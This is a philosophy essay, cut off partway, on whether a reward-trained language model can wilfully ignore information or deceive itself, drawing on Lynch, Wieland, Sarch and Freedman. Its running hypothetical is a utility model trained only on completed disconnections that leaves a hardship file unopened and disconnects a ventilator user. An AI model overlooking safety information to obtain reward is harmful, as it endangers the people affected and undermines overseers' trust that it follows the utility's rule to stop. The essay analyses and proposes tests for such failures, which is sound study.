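# Can a trained model choose not to see without intention or self-deception?

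## What does it mean to choose not to see, and how could that be asked of a trained model?

Affected ignorance is ignorance of something one could and should know, caused by not wanting to know it. Lawyers call it willful ignorance or willful blindness, as when a defendant pleads an ignorance that he arranged for himself. Training an AI model by reward can lead it to overlook information that would get in the way of the rewarded action, even though nobody planned this. It is an open question whether such a model could have a motive for overlooking the information, or whether training merely causes it to.

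The stock human example is Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister. In *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, the philosopher Lynch quotes a passage from Speer's memoirs about a warning from his friend Karl Hanke. Hanke had visited a concentration camp, probably Auschwitz, and advised Speer never to accept an invitation to inspect one. Speer writes that he did not question Hanke, Himmler or Hitler, and did not investigate, out of "fear of discovering something which might have made me turn from my course". Lynch thinks the warning gave Speer only a suspicion. Hanke might have said the same after seeing prisoners in awful living conditions, so Speer could not infer from the warning that the camps existed for killing.

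Lynch takes Speer at his word only for the sake of argument, and there are good reasons to doubt him. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Letter proves Speer knew of Holocaust plan* (2007), Speer admitted in a private letter of December 1971 that he was in the room on 6 October 1943 when Himmler announced the killing of all Jews. He had always insisted that he left the conference before Himmler spoke. DW's *Albert Speer and the myth of 'the good Nazi'* (2020) names historians who have discredited his story since his death, including Magnus Brechtken, whose biography of Speer appeared in 2017. The Fritz Bauer Forum's review of that biography, *About a German success story*, credits Brechtken with using documents to prove Speer's part in the crimes. If the letter is true, Speer knew by October 1943, and in his memoirs he passed off knowledge as a refusal to know. The passage still describes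 what such a refusal would be like, which is all Lynch needs from it. But the case also shows that a person's later account settles little about why he did not look.

### Cause, motive and intention

If Speer's account is true, he did not know, he feared what he might find, and he kept away from it on purpose. These three things need not occur together, as simpler cases show.

A cause of ignorance is whatever produces it. Lynch imagines a man, Burke, whose symptoms point either to a harmless condition or to an incurable and usually fatal one. In one version, Burke is so depressed that he doesn't care about anything, so he doesn't see a doctor even though he suspects the illness may be serious. His depression causes his ignorance of what is wrong with him, but it has nothing to do with what the doctor would tell him.

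A motive is narrower. It is a want or fear about what one would learn that helps explain why one does not learn it. In Lynch's main version, Burke deliberately stays away from the doctor because he would rather not know that he has the fatal condition. Burke could also have this motive without planning to stay ignorant. He might never decide to avoid the doctor, but find every week that something else seems more pressing because he dreads the result.

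An intention is an aim that one acts on. Lynch suggests that Speer may have turned a conversation away from the camps to remain ignorant of what happened there. If he did, he was acting to preserve his ignorance, which goes beyond preferring it.

One way to tell the depressed Burke from the frightened one is to suppose that the fatal condition became curable. The frightened man would have less to dread and might well make the appointment, while the depressed man would still stay at home. This test detects a motive but does not distinguish it from an intention, since a man who schemes to avoid bad news and a man whom dread merely slows down would both respond to the better prognosis.

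Lynch takes another human case from the philosopher Holly Smith. A doctor treats a premature baby with a procedure that damages the baby's eyesight. He would have known how to avoid the damage if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal, but he had spent his time on other things, none of them in order to remain ignorant. Kornhauser, in an essay that sorts the possible meanings of "deliberate ignorance", separates a direct decision not to know a fact from an indirect one, in which a person decides to know some other fact instead. A doctor who spends the evening reading a different journal has made only the indirect kind of decision. His ignorance is a by-product of what he was doing, but he may still deserve blame for it.

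### What training does to a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The computation uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly each intermediate result affects later ones. The program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some of the text it writes may be a command, such as an instruction to open a file, which other software carries out, so the model can act on things outside the text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to tell one mind from another in language models, points out that reading and writing are the same operation for a model, because both are passes through the same weights.

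Training is the process that sets the weights. It starts with prediction: a procedure adjusts the weights, over a huge body of existing text, so that the token which actually comes next gets a higher probability. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task, a scoring program or a person gives the attempt a number, called the reward, and the procedure changes the weights so that attempts with high scores become more likely. In its simplest form the change is

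$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $s$ for the model's input text, $a$ for what the model did, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability the model assigned to doing it. $R$ is the reward, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The term with the $\nabla$ is the gradient, which has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the logarithm of that probability would change if the weight increased slightly. Adding the gradient to the weights makes $a$ more probable the next time $s$, or something like $s$, comes up. A larger reward changes the weights more, a reward of zero leaves them unchanged, and a negative reward makes $a$ less probable. Developers add many refinements, but this step, the gradient update, is the core.

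The reward is a number in the training procedure. Unlike a rat given a pellet, the model never processes its reward unless someone writes the score into the text. When a company deploys a finished model, the weights normally stay fixed and no one needs to compute a reward. So if a deployed model fails to look at something, it isn't being rewarded for that at the time. Earlier updates made the behavior likely, and it persists because the weights haven't changed. A model might also represent the reward used in its training and act to obtain it, but that claim needs separate evidence.

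### Two things called attention

When a language model overlooks something, it fails to attend to it, but that failure is not necessarily in the component called attention.

In the ordinary sense, an organism directs its attention. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as the ability to flexibly control limited computational resources. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes the common view among neuroscientists that the brain uses attention to select a meaningful part of its input for perception, learning or memory. A person can direct attention away from a thing as well as toward it, so attention is relevant to how people choose not to see.

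The other sense comes from the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which researchers at Google Brain introduced in 2017. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the computation in two steps. For each token, the network produces three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It first compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens and rescales the resulting compatibility scores into attention weights, which are computed anew for each text, unlike the weights set in training. It then adds up the value lists in proportion to the attention weights, and the sum becomes the token's new, context-dependent description. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "We were sitting on the river bank", where a high score between "river" and "bank" lets the network represent "bank"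 as the side of a river rather than a place that keeps money. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that repeating this process layer after layer progressively refines what each token means in its context.

The encyclopedia calls the name "potentially misleading" because cognitive science did not directly inspire the design. Still, *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), which uses transformers to predict human reading times, notes parallels between their attention and the way people use cues to retrieve words from memory. It also cautions that the mechanisms it tests were not designed to model human language processing. The review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) reports that studies comparing attention weights with readers' eye movements have found varying degrees of agreement. But resembling how people read a sentence does not amount to controlling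 what to look into.

Attention weights are poor evidence of attention in the ordinary sense because the network computes them for every text, whatever the model goes on to do. They measure how much of one token's value list goes into the description of another at one point in the network. *Where is the Mind?* counts 64,000 separate streams of attention behind a single prediction by the model Llama 3 70B after 100 tokens of text (8 parallel computations in each of 80 layers, over 100 earlier positions). Information that gets a low weight in one stream can still travel through another, and later layers may not use information that gets a high weight. Most importantly, the weights cover only text that the model already has, so if a model never opens a file, there are no attention weights on the file's contents to inspect.

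### The hardship file

Suppose a utility company uses a language model to disconnect households that have not paid. Before disconnecting a household, the model may open its hardship file. If the file shows that a resident depends on medical equipment, the model must stop. In training, the model is rewarded only for completed disconnections. Once trained, it disconnects a home where someone relies on a ventilator, and the ventilator was listed in the file.

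This could have happened without anyone at the utility wanting it. The engineer who wrote the reward may have been thinking only about unpaid bills. If training produced the failure and the failure is stable, it is a case of *trained inattention*, a lasting failure to seek, represent or use some piece of information. The term applies whether or not anything motivates the failure, and it covers three quite different events inside the utility's system.

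The model may never open the file. The word "ventilator" then never enters the text it processes, and the log of its commands is enough to show that it didn't open the file. This is the closest match to Speer, who did not ask, Burke, who did not go, and the doctor, who did not read his journal.

The model might also open the file but never form a representation of the danger. A representation is a pattern of activity inside the network that stands for something and that later steps can use. *Where is the Mind?* gives an example. Someone asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its line ended in "rabbit". A pattern for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the first word of the new line. In the utility's case, the network would process the hardship file's tokens without forming a pattern that stands for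 a threat to the resident. People do something similar when their eyes travel down a page and they take nothing in. This failure is much harder to establish than an unopened file, because a researcher who finds no such pattern may have searched in the wrong place.

The remaining possibility is that the pattern forms but has no effect, so the model represents the danger and still issues the command to disconnect. Researchers can test for this by strengthening or deleting the pattern and checking whether the command changes. It is doubtful whether this counts as ignorance. Kornhauser says people use the word for disregarding a fact as well as for lacking a belief. Lynch treats knowledge and ignorance as contraries, so a person who really knows a thing cannot be willfully ignorant of it. If the 1971 letter is accurate, Speer is an example of this case, because he had heard and carried on anyway.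 Whether an unused pattern in a network amounts to knowing anything is a separate question.

Which of the three failures, if any, could be motivated? Training could have caused all of them, since the updates that made disconnections more likely also shaped everything else the model does. But a motive would require something in the model that relates to the file's contents roughly as Burke's dread relates to his diagnosis. The unopened file looks like the best candidate because the model had another command available and did not issue it, but the doctor also had another option and did not take it. When no representation of the danger forms, it is hard to see what the model could be avoiding. If one forms but goes unused, the model has something to avoid, but has in some sense already seen it.

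## Must someone who chooses not to know suspect the truth?

Burke dreads the doctor's verdict because he already suspects what it might be, but a model that leaves a hardship file shut may have no idea what is in it. Philosophers disagree about whether a person in the model's position could count as choosing not to know, mostly because they disagree about how much a person must be aware of to avoid something.

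### Wishing not to know

The idea of affected ignorance goes back at least to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. *Whether ignorance causes involuntariness*, an article in his *Summa Theologiae*, sorts cases of ignorance by how they relate to the will. Suppose a hunter shoots at what he takes for a stag and kills a man, who happens to be an enemy he wanted dead. His ignorance made no difference to the act, because he would have killed the man knowingly. But an archer who takes proper care and still hits a passer-by had no duty to know that someone was coming, and he wouldn't have shot if he had known.

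In other cases the ignorance is itself voluntary. A man may wish not to know so that he has an excuse for sinning or nothing to hold him back from it, which Aquinas calls affected ignorance. He may also fail, through passion or habit, to consider what he could and should consider, or he may never take the trouble to learn it. A later article, *Whether ignorance excuses from sin altogether*, adds the man whose work keeps him too busy to learn what would have restrained him. Smith's doctor, who has not read his journal, resembles this busy man.

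Aquinas does not say that a man who wishes not to know must suspect anything in particular. His example is from the Book of Job: "We desire not the knowledge of Thy ways." Someone could have such a general wish without suspecting that any particular act of his is forbidden.

The hunter's case also suggests testing the utility's model by pasting the contents of the hardship file into the text it reads. If the model disconnects the home anyway, its ignorance made no difference, like the hunter's. If it stops, its ignorance did make a difference, but that still wouldn't show that it left the file unopened *because* the contents would have stopped it.

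### Four people who could have known

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams took up the idea in *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994), which argues against the view that a culture can leave its members unable to know that a practice such as slavery is wrong. She thought they could have known, and that theirs was affected ignorance, which she described as "choosing not to know what one can and should know".

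Wieland (2016), in *Willful Ignorance*, retells four of her examples. A torturer calls one of her methods "the parrot's swing" and so hides from herself the suffering she inflicts. The head of an investment bank insists on not hearing how the bank makes its profits, which it makes illegally. A mother doesn't ask how her son can afford to buy her expensive presents, and he is a drug dealer. A university administrator refuses to investigate a complaint of harassment against a colleague, who is guilty. (Moody-Adams left it open whether the bad news was true. Wieland assumes that it was, for simplicity.)

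Moody-Adams's definition mentions a choice but not a suspicion, and she tends to infer the choice when the person could have known and had reasons not to look. Still, it's natural to imagine all four as suspecting something, and Moody-Adams herself suggested to Wieland that her characters have at least a vague suspicion. The banker is the clearest case, since people don't usually insist on not hearing about things they think are harmless.

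Benson argues in *Culture and Responsibility* (2001) that this inference is too quick. Aristotle was a privileged free man in a slaveholding society, so he had every incentive to leave slavery unexamined. Yet he considered objections, disagreed with the usual Greek justifications, and concluded that some slavery was natural. He was badly wrong, but he hadn't refused to consider the question. Benson also imagines a man born into slavery in ancient Greece who has largely come to accept it. Even if this man could have worked out that slavery was wrong, it wouldn't follow that he had refused to, or that anyone could fairly have expected him to.

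The same caution applies to the model. It could have opened the file, and in training it stood to lose a reward by stopping. These facts are compatible with avoidance, but also with the model having simply learned to do something else.

### Lynch's six conditions

Lynch closes this gap by writing the suspicion into the definition. On Lynch's analysis, a person is willfully ignorant of a proposition *p* if and only if:

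1. *p* is true.
2. The person has a warranted suspicion that *p*.
3. There is something he could do, or stop doing, that would settle whether *p*, and he knows this.
4. Doing so would not be exorbitantly demanding, either this once or as a consistent practice.
5. He avoids doing it because he does not want to know that *p*.
6. He should know that *p*, or at least it is arguable that he should.

The fourth condition mentions a consistent practice because of people like Farrell, who wonders in a supermarket whether a villainous corporation made his toothbrush. He could easily look it up. But if he has a duty to investigate the toothbrush, he has the same duty for everything else he buys, which may be too much to ask. This excuse doesn't apply to the utility's model, which needs to open only one file per disconnection.

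The second and fifth conditions matter most here. The suspicion can be anything from a faint hunch to a strong one, but it can't amount to knowledge. Lynch thinks it can't amount to true belief either, because we would hardly call someone ignorant of a thing he correctly believes. Disbelief also rules out suspicion. If Speer had been confident that Hanke saw nothing worse at the camp than Speer could tolerate, he would have had no open question to avoid. To avoid finding out whether *p*, a person must not know whether *p*, must be aware that he doesn't know, and must deliberately leave things that way.

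For Lynch, the suspicion must also rest on proper evidence. He imagines a hypochondriac Burke. A fortune-teller has predicted health problems, Burke has read an alarming article about the disease, and worry is making him feel unwell. By coincidence he does have the disease, but it hasn't caused any symptoms yet. He avoids the doctor out of fear. Lynch would not call him willfully ignorant, because nobody would expect a person to get a check-up on such grounds, though Lynch allows that some readers will disagree. Those readers have a point if the question is about motive, since this Burke's fear keeps him at home just as a well-founded fear would. The demand for evidence seems to bear on whether we can criticize him rather than on why he stays away.

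The fifth condition comes from legal theory. Husak and Callender (1994) required that a willfully ignorant defendant have a motive for remaining unaware. Wieland quotes them as saying that the failure to learn more cannot come from "mere laziness, stupidity, or the absence of curiosity". The depressed Burke meets the second condition but not this one.

Not wanting to know that *p* is also different from wanting *p* to be false. Lynch describes a boss who presses his subordinates for results and makes it understood that, if they break the law, he doesn't want to hear about it. He may not care whether they break it; he only wants to be able to deny that he knew. So a researcher looking for a motive in the disconnection model need only find something that counts against *finding out* whether anyone in the house is ill, not anything like a hope that nobody is.

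### Wieland drops the suspicion

The depressed Burke shows that a person can suspect without avoiding. Wieland defends the converse, that a person can avoid without suspecting.

Wieland builds his account from Moody-Adams's four cases. He thinks the knowledge would be inconvenient in all four, but only the torturer and the banker stay ignorant because they want to go on doing something wrong. The administrator has no wish for the harassment to continue but would look bad for having failed to prevent it. The mother isn't after more presents, but she loves her son, and he is the one doing wrong. On Wieland's account, a person is therefore willfully ignorant of *p* if *p* implies that she or someone else is doing wrong, she should have considered *p*, she could have considered it, and she doesn't *because it is inconvenient for her*.

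These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. You probably don't know what the weather is in Amsterdam right now and don't want to know. Wieland calls that willful ignorance too, though a boring kind.

He then raises a puzzle for his own view. If a person is completely unaware that she is avoiding some information, it's hard to see how she could be choosing to avoid it. If she is aware of it, she seems to know there is a serious risk that the bad news is true, and it's hard to see how she is still ignorant. Lynch's appeal to suspicion is meant to avoid both problems, since someone who suspects the truth is aware enough to choose but doesn't know. Wieland argues instead that neither problem is a real obstacle.

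Wieland quickly answers the worry about awareness with an example. If you know that 10%, or even 90%, of a company's products come from slavery-like conditions and you buy one without checking, you are willfully ignorant of whether yours is among them. Lynch could accept both cases. But if someone believes that *all* the products come from such conditions and pushes the belief out of mind, Wieland would still call her willfully ignorant, while Lynch would not.

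It is harder to say whether someone who suspects nothing can be willfully ignorant. Wieland's main argument against requiring suspicion is about shoppers. Those who care about working conditions often suspect that the products they buy were made in bad ones, while those who don't care typically suspect nothing. If willful ignorance required suspicion, only the conscientious shoppers could be guilty of it. That seems backwards to him, since the external barriers to finding out are the same for everyone.

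This argument isn't convincing. Equal barriers show that nothing prevented either shopper from finding out, but not that either was avoiding anything. Nothing prevented the depressed Burke from seeing a doctor either. And if the indifferent shopper really doesn't care how workers live, the truth wouldn't be inconvenient for her, since learning it wouldn't make her stop buying or think less of herself. If it would shake her, she wasn't so indifferent. Callousness may well be worse than willful ignorance, but that doesn't make it a kind of willful ignorance.

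Wieland's argument is stronger with a variant of the mother example, in which she doesn't suspect her son of dealing drugs and believes he doesn't, despite plenty of evidence that he does. It's plausible that she fails to connect the presents with his income because she loves him. But that explanation depends on her having the evidence in front of her, and the model with the unopened file may have had no such evidence.

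### The phone call

Wieland considers an objection that bears directly on the unopened file. Suppose someone phones you with inconvenient information about something you are doing. You don't know they have this information, and you don't answer because you dislike phone calls. If you could have answered and had a duty to, are you willfully ignorant?

Surely not, even if the caller tries every day and you never pick up. Wieland agrees. His account requires that you not consider *p* because doing so is inconvenient, and he replies that the inconvenience of what you would have heard didn't cause you not to answer. You'd have let the phone ring even if the caller had been offering you a prize.

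The reply is right about the phone call, but the whole account now depends on that causal relationship, and Wieland says little about it. He requires it to be "non-deviant", meaning that the omission is a normal or typical result of the inconvenience. He says he offers no further analysis, though he finds it plausible that the relationship can hold when the person is unaware of it.

He needs the qualification to rule out cases in which someone else does the avoiding. Suppose a friend knows that the news would ruin your weekend and hides your phone. You miss the call because the information would have been inconvenient for you, but the causal chain from that inconvenience to your ignorance is the wrong kind, since it runs through your friend's decision. Something similar could happen at a utility whose managers find hardship cases a nuisance and set up the training so that the model doesn't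 open the file.

It is harder to say what the right kind of causal chain would be for a person who suspects nothing. Information that has never reached you can't hurt in advance, so something has to connect its unpleasantness to your not answering the phone. You might sense what the call may be about, but then you have a suspicion, or something close to one. Or perhaps years of bad news by telephone taught you to dislike the ringing, and you have since forgotten why. In that case the inconvenience of *earlier* calls helps explain why you miss today's. Wieland's qualification doesn't settle whether this is a normal result of inconvenience or just a habit with an unpleasant origin. We have a rough sense of what is normal for people because we are familiar with dread and its effects, but we have no comparable sense of what is normal for a trained network. His account therefore leaves open whether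 training can supply the right kind of link.

Wieland answers one more objection, which he credits to Phil Robichaud. Someone who learns the truth may think, "good that I was ignorant", and her relief might show that her ignorance was luck rather than a choice. Wieland replies that she couldn't be glad, because the news is inconvenient. That seems wrong, since a banker who collected ten years of bonuses before learning where they came from could hate the news and still be glad not to have learned it sooner. But the objection fails anyway, because a banker who had avoided the truth on purpose would be just as relieved, so relief doesn't show whether the ignorance was chosen.

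### The salad dressing

Criminal courts have a practical reason to insist on suspicion, because willful ignorance can stand in for knowledge when a crime requires knowledge. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, describes the chief executive of an invented company, CarCo, who suspects that his managers are doctoring emissions tests. He turns down an internal investigation, says the money should go into the new headquarters, and orders his advisers never to mention the matter again. The managers were cheating, and a court could treat him as if he had known.

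On Sarch's basic account, a willfully ignorant person must have a sufficiently serious suspicion that *p*, short of practical certainty, and must deliberately fail to take reasonably available steps to find out. The suspicion needn't be very strong. Although the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, refers to awareness of a "high probability", Sarch thinks that a courier who sees a 30–40% chance of drugs in the suitcase and deliberately avoids finding out is already willfully ignorant.

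Most courts take "deliberately" to mean that the person aims to stay ignorant. Sarch mostly discusses this reading but favors a wider one, on which a person stays ignorant deliberately if he knows that what he is doing will keep him from learning the truth. An executive who only cared about his headquarters could then count as deliberately ignorant even if he did not dread the result of the investigation. The wider reading is therefore stricter than Wieland about suspicion but less strict than Lynch about motive.

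In reply to Wieland, Sarch grants that a notion of willful ignorance without suspicion might suit moral evaluation. In his example, a host should realize that his salad dressing may contain traces of seafood, and a guest he dislikes has a seafood allergy. His dislike subconsciously affects him so that the possibility "ceases to be salient", and he serves the dressing without checking. Sarch classes this as a kind of negligence. It can't substitute for knowledge in court, because it falls short even of recklessness, which involves taking a risk that one is aware of. He puts such people in a separate category, sub-willful motivated ignorance, in which a person is not fully aware of the risks of what he is doing. He argues that this ignorance can justify treating some negligent people as if they were reckless. He also says that it matters little whether one sets up a new category or widens the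 definition of "willful", and to that extent his dispute with Wieland is about terminology.

The example is still the best evidence that a motive can produce ignorance without a conscious suspicion. The host's dislike explains why he doesn't check the label, and he needn't have planned anything. But he does know about the allergy, or at least has the information stored somewhere, and he has the dressing in his hand. If he had never heard of the allergy, his dislike couldn't have steered him away from the label in particular. Lynch claims that anyone who avoids unwelcome evidence must be aware of at least a potential threat. The example suggests that this requirement is too strong, but something in the host must still register the threat if the motive is to affect what he does at that moment.

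### Incentives that nobody notices

Freedman (2024), in *Knowing Better*, agrees with Lynch that ignorance isn't willful unless the person has an inkling of the truth. But she thinks ignorance without that inkling can still be motivated, and she criticizes Wieland for using "willful" and "motivated" interchangeably.

Freedman borrows a classification from the philosopher Rik Peels. A person may be ignorant of a truth because she has considered and rejected it, considered it and suspended judgment, or never considered it. Peels calls the last of these *deep* ignorance. Freedman's central example of motivated ignorance is what the philosopher Charles Mills called white ignorance, a pattern of error and missing knowledge in which race plays a causal role. Black people make up nearly 13% of the US population and hold less than 3% of its wealth. Anyone can find these figures online in about 15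 minutes. A white American who has never wondered about them isn't avoiding the answer, but her ignorance spares her from thinking about advantages she didn't earn. For Freedman, that is enough to make it deep *motivated* ignorance. She requires that the incentive exist, but not that the person be aware of it.

Having an incentive in this sense doesn't mean having a motive like Burke's. Suppose a couple marry without knowing that married people pay less tax. The lower tax was an incentive to marry, but it isn't why they married. Similarly, Freedman's white American may not know of her incentive to be ignorant, and it may not be why she is ignorant.

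Freedman restricts motivated ignorance to circumstances of unequal power between social groups, in which members of the dominant group benefit at the expense of others. She mentions that she took Istanbul for the capital of Turkey, and that not knowing such things leaves room in her memory for something better. This doesn't count as motivated ignorance, because she doesn't benefit at anyone else's expense. White South Africans' ignorance of how they still profit from apartheid is motivated in her sense, but their ignorance about Indigenous people in Canada is not. An impoverished Black American may be spared pain by not learning the history of his own subordination. Freedman allows that he has an incentive of a sort, but she doesn't count his ignorance as genuinely motivated, because it leaves no one else worse off.

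Without the restriction, the idea might apply to the disconnection model. The model has never considered the ventilator, one command would have revealed it, and someone else bears the harm. But then it's unclear why the mistake about Turkey shouldn't count too. One could drop only the requirement about social groups and keep the one about harm to others, which would at least exclude trivia.

More importantly, there would still be no dominant group, which Mills's account uses to explain the ignorance. The group's members benefit from certain falsehoods, and institutions built around those benefits keep the falsehoods in circulation, so it is no coincidence that the ignorance suits the people who have it. Without the group, there is only a correlation between being ignorant and being better off. Anyone who calls the model's ignorance "motivated" in Freedman's sense would have to find another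 mechanism to explain that correlation, presumably in the training. They would also have to say who benefits, because the utility gains from a disconnection but it isn't obvious that the model does.

### The model under each definition

For the version of the case in which the model never opens the file, we will assume that the utility's rule about medical equipment is enough to say that the model "should" have looked. We don't know from the story whether anything else in front of the model, such as a note on the customer's account, hinted at medical equipment.

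| Definition | Verdict | Further fact |
|---|---|---|
| Aquinas: affected ignorance | Depends | Does anything in the model amount to a wish not to know? |
| Moody-Adams: affected ignorance | Depends | Did the model choose ignorance, or only do something else? |
| Lynch: willful ignorance | Conditions 1, 3, 4 and 6 met; 2 and 5 depend | Did the text give grounds for suspicion, did the model represent the danger as possible, and did it leave the file shut so as not to find out? |
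| Wieland: willful ignorance | All met except the causal link, which depends | Did the inconvenience of what such files show cause the omission in a normal way, and was it inconvenient for the model? |
| Sarch: willful ignorance | Depends | Did the model suspect the danger and deliberately not check? |
| Sarch: sub-willful motivated ignorance | Depends | Did something the model wants keep a possible danger out of consideration? |
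| Freedman: deep motivated ignorance | Not met | None: the model belongs to no dominant social group |

For both Lynch and Wieland, the missing fact is largely whether the model leaves the file shut because of what it might find there. It might instead do so because opening a file takes an extra command, or because opening files never earned a reward. Lynch also requires that the reason depend on a suspicion about this particular household.

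One can test for the suspicion by changing one line in the customer's account. In one version a note mentions a weekly delivery of oxygen, and in the other a weekly delivery of groceries. If the model opens the file less often when the note mentions oxygen, that is *selective avoidance*, which means looking less specifically when an unwelcome finding is likely. It would be good evidence that the model registers the danger and leaves the file shut because of it. If the model opens the file more often, it registers the danger and looks into it. If the note makes no difference, suspicion about this household probably doesn't explain the omission, and Lynch's definition doesn't apply.

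Wieland's account might still apply. A model that ignores the note could have learned not to open any files because, over thousands of training attempts, opening one sometimes meant having to stop. It would then be like the man who has forgotten why he dislikes the telephone.

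## Is refusing to look a form of self-deception, and must it be intended?

Many writers treat willful ignorance as a kind of self-deception. Lynch quotes several of them, including the psychologist Albert Bandura, and mentions that Kathie Jenni reads Speer's response to Hanke's warning this way. If they are right, a model that leaves the hardship file shut has chosen not to see only if it has also deceived itself. That is a demanding condition, because a network deceives itself only if what it wants or feels leads it to hold a belief, or a degree of confidence, that its own evidence doesn't support.

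### Steering clear and holding out

Lynch thinks these writers have confused willful ignorance with self-deception. A typical self-deceiver already has evidence that something unwelcome is true, but maintains a belief that goes against it. Burke suspects that he may be seriously ill, as his symptoms should lead him to, and has only made sure that he won't learn more. Lynch describes this kind of willful ignorance as "a matter of steering clear of evidence".

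The two therefore involve different behavior. A self-deceiver has already had the bad news, so he can't avoid it and has to argue it away. Speer would have deceived himself if he had told himself that Hanke was easily shocked, or must have seen an isolated incident, and had concluded that there was nothing to worry about. Lynch also allows for mixed cases. Burke would be one if he stayed away from the doctor and also tried to keep his suspicion out of mind.

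Willful ignorance and self-deception also differ in how aware a person can be of what he is doing. Burke can be fully aware that he is staying away in order not to know, and still stay away. Lynch argues that nobody can be fully aware of being self-deceived, because a person who sees that a belief is unwarranted no longer holds it. For this reason, he thinks that willful ignorance is usually more blameworthy, and that self-deception may be closer to negligence.

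Lynch has a further argument that doesn't depend on any particular theory of self-deception. Deceiving someone, he says, means causing a false belief or at least raising someone's confidence in a falsehood. When the Americans abandoned their embassy in Saigon, the staff presumably shredded sensitive documents, which kept the communists from learning things but didn't deceive them. But suppose a woman selling a property suspects that a field behind it is contaminated, and she steers the buyers away from it without lying. She deceives them, because they trust her to mention any hazard and so assume that there isn't one. Burke makes no such assumption about his health, so he keeps something from himself without deceiving himself.

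Wieland disagrees, though only in a footnote. He thinks that both willful ignorance and self-deception can be unintentional, and that they share symptoms such as denying that an act is wrong, treating it as trivial, or inventing bad reasons for it. For instance, shoppers may tell themselves that buying a product creates jobs, whatever the working conditions. But he thinks that willful ignorance, unlike self-deception, doesn't always come with these symptoms.

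The shared symptoms don't prove much. A shopper who defends sweatshops because they create jobs has already partly admitted that her shirt came from one, so she is arguing with evidence as well as avoiding it, and Lynch can say so. Since Wieland grants that willful ignorance can occur without the symptoms, he needs some other reason to think that it is like self-deception in those cases.

Lynch has a better case about intention. He calls unintentional willful ignorance an oxymoron, but this is mostly a point about the word "willful". He can refuse to apply that word to Sarch's host, who has no plan to stay ignorant about the salad dressing. He would still need to explain what part the host's dislike of his guest plays in that ignorance.

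Lynch's distinction also separates two possible failures at the utility. A model that never opens the hardship file might be avoiding evidence. If it opened the file, read about the ventilator, and wrote in its working notes, without support, that the entry was probably out of date, it would look more like it was resisting evidence. Finding one of these failures would not be evidence of the other.

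### The liar and the dupe

The idea that self-deception must be intended comes largely from comparing it to lying. A deceiver usually sets out to make another person believe something the deceiver thinks is false. On an intentionalist account, self-deceivers similarly intend to form or keep a belief that their evidence doesn't support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), the comparison is attractive because it explains how self-deception differs from an honest mistake and why we hold people responsible for it.

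Griffioen (2010), in *The irrational project*, imagines Parker, a neurologist and expert on Parkinson's disease. His hands tremble until he starts a voluntary task, he stumbles when nothing is in his way, and he has begun to shuffle when he walks. He knows the disease runs in his family. Parker says he is under a lot of stress at work.

Suppose Parker is lying to himself, as he might lie to a patient. Then he faces two paradoxes. As the liar, he must believe that his symptoms are not just stress, and as the dupe, he must believe that they are. It's hard to see how he could believe both at once, and philosophers call this the static paradox. The dynamic paradox is that Parker has to know what he is up to in order to carry out his plan, but a trick doesn't usually work on someone who knows about it.

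A minority of philosophers conclude that self-deception is impossible or incoherent. Others reject the comparison with lying. Lynch (2009), in *Prospects for an Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, traces the view that self-deception must be intended partly to an invalid analysis of phrases of the form "doing something to oneself". A man can cut himself while shaving without intending to, and the grammar of "he deceived himself" doesn't show that he intended the deception.

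Neither paradox arises for Burke. He suspects that he is ill and does not also believe that he is well. His plan also works even though he knows about it. He can say to himself "I'm not going, because I don't want to know" and he still won't know. So a person can refuse to look on purpose without any division in his mind. The same should be true of a model. Intending to leave something unread requires much less of a network than tricking itself would.

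### Davidson's divided mind

The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that self-deceivers have both the intention and the contradictory beliefs. He tried to remove the static paradox by distinguishing two states that are easy to confuse. If $B(p)$ means that a person believes $p$, then

$$B(p) \text{ and } B(\neg p) \quad \text{is different from} \quad B(p \wedge \neg p)$$

Having two beliefs that can't both be true is different from having a single belief in a contradiction. Davidson thought the first was possible as long as something kept the two beliefs apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* quotes his description of such a mind as "not wholly integrated". Davidson denied that the parts of a divided mind are separate agents. David Pears, who also divided the mind, sometimes seemed willing to treat a part of it as a separate agent.

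In Davidson's theory, the unwelcome belief both motivates self-deception and sustains it. For example, a Nazi official's recognition that his actions implicate him in serious evil moves him to convince himself that they don't. If he lost that belief altogether, he would have no reason to keep up the effort, so it has to stay in his mind and keep affecting him without his noticing.

It's unclear what the boundary is, though. Lynch (2014), in *Self-Deception and Shifts of Attention*, points out that Davidson admitted the talk of partitions was metaphorical, and suggests two things it could literally mean. The official might not be thinking about the belief, or he might have forgotten it. Everyone has many beliefs they aren't thinking about, so the first reading doesn't explain how he is deceived. The second makes sense, but then we need to know how a person can forget something on purpose.

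A neural network could meet part of Davidson's theory of self-deception. One pattern could stand for "someone here depends on a ventilator" and another, elsewhere in the computation, for "nobody here depends on medical equipment", with no later step that compares them. Davidson also requires the first pattern to be part of the reason the second one formed. If researchers deleted the first pattern and the second formed anyway, the network would contain a contradiction but would not have deceived itself.

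### Intention without contradictory beliefs

William Talbott and José Luis Bermúdez hold that self-deception is intentional but doesn't require contradictory beliefs. In Talbott's version, a self-deceiver wants to believe something whether or not it is true, and intentionally biases his thinking in its favor. He doesn't have to start out believing it is false, so Parker could be unsure about his tremors. Talbott also wants to avoid inventing special compartments in the mind, and allows only "innocent" divisions, which we already need to explain behavior unrelated to self-deception.

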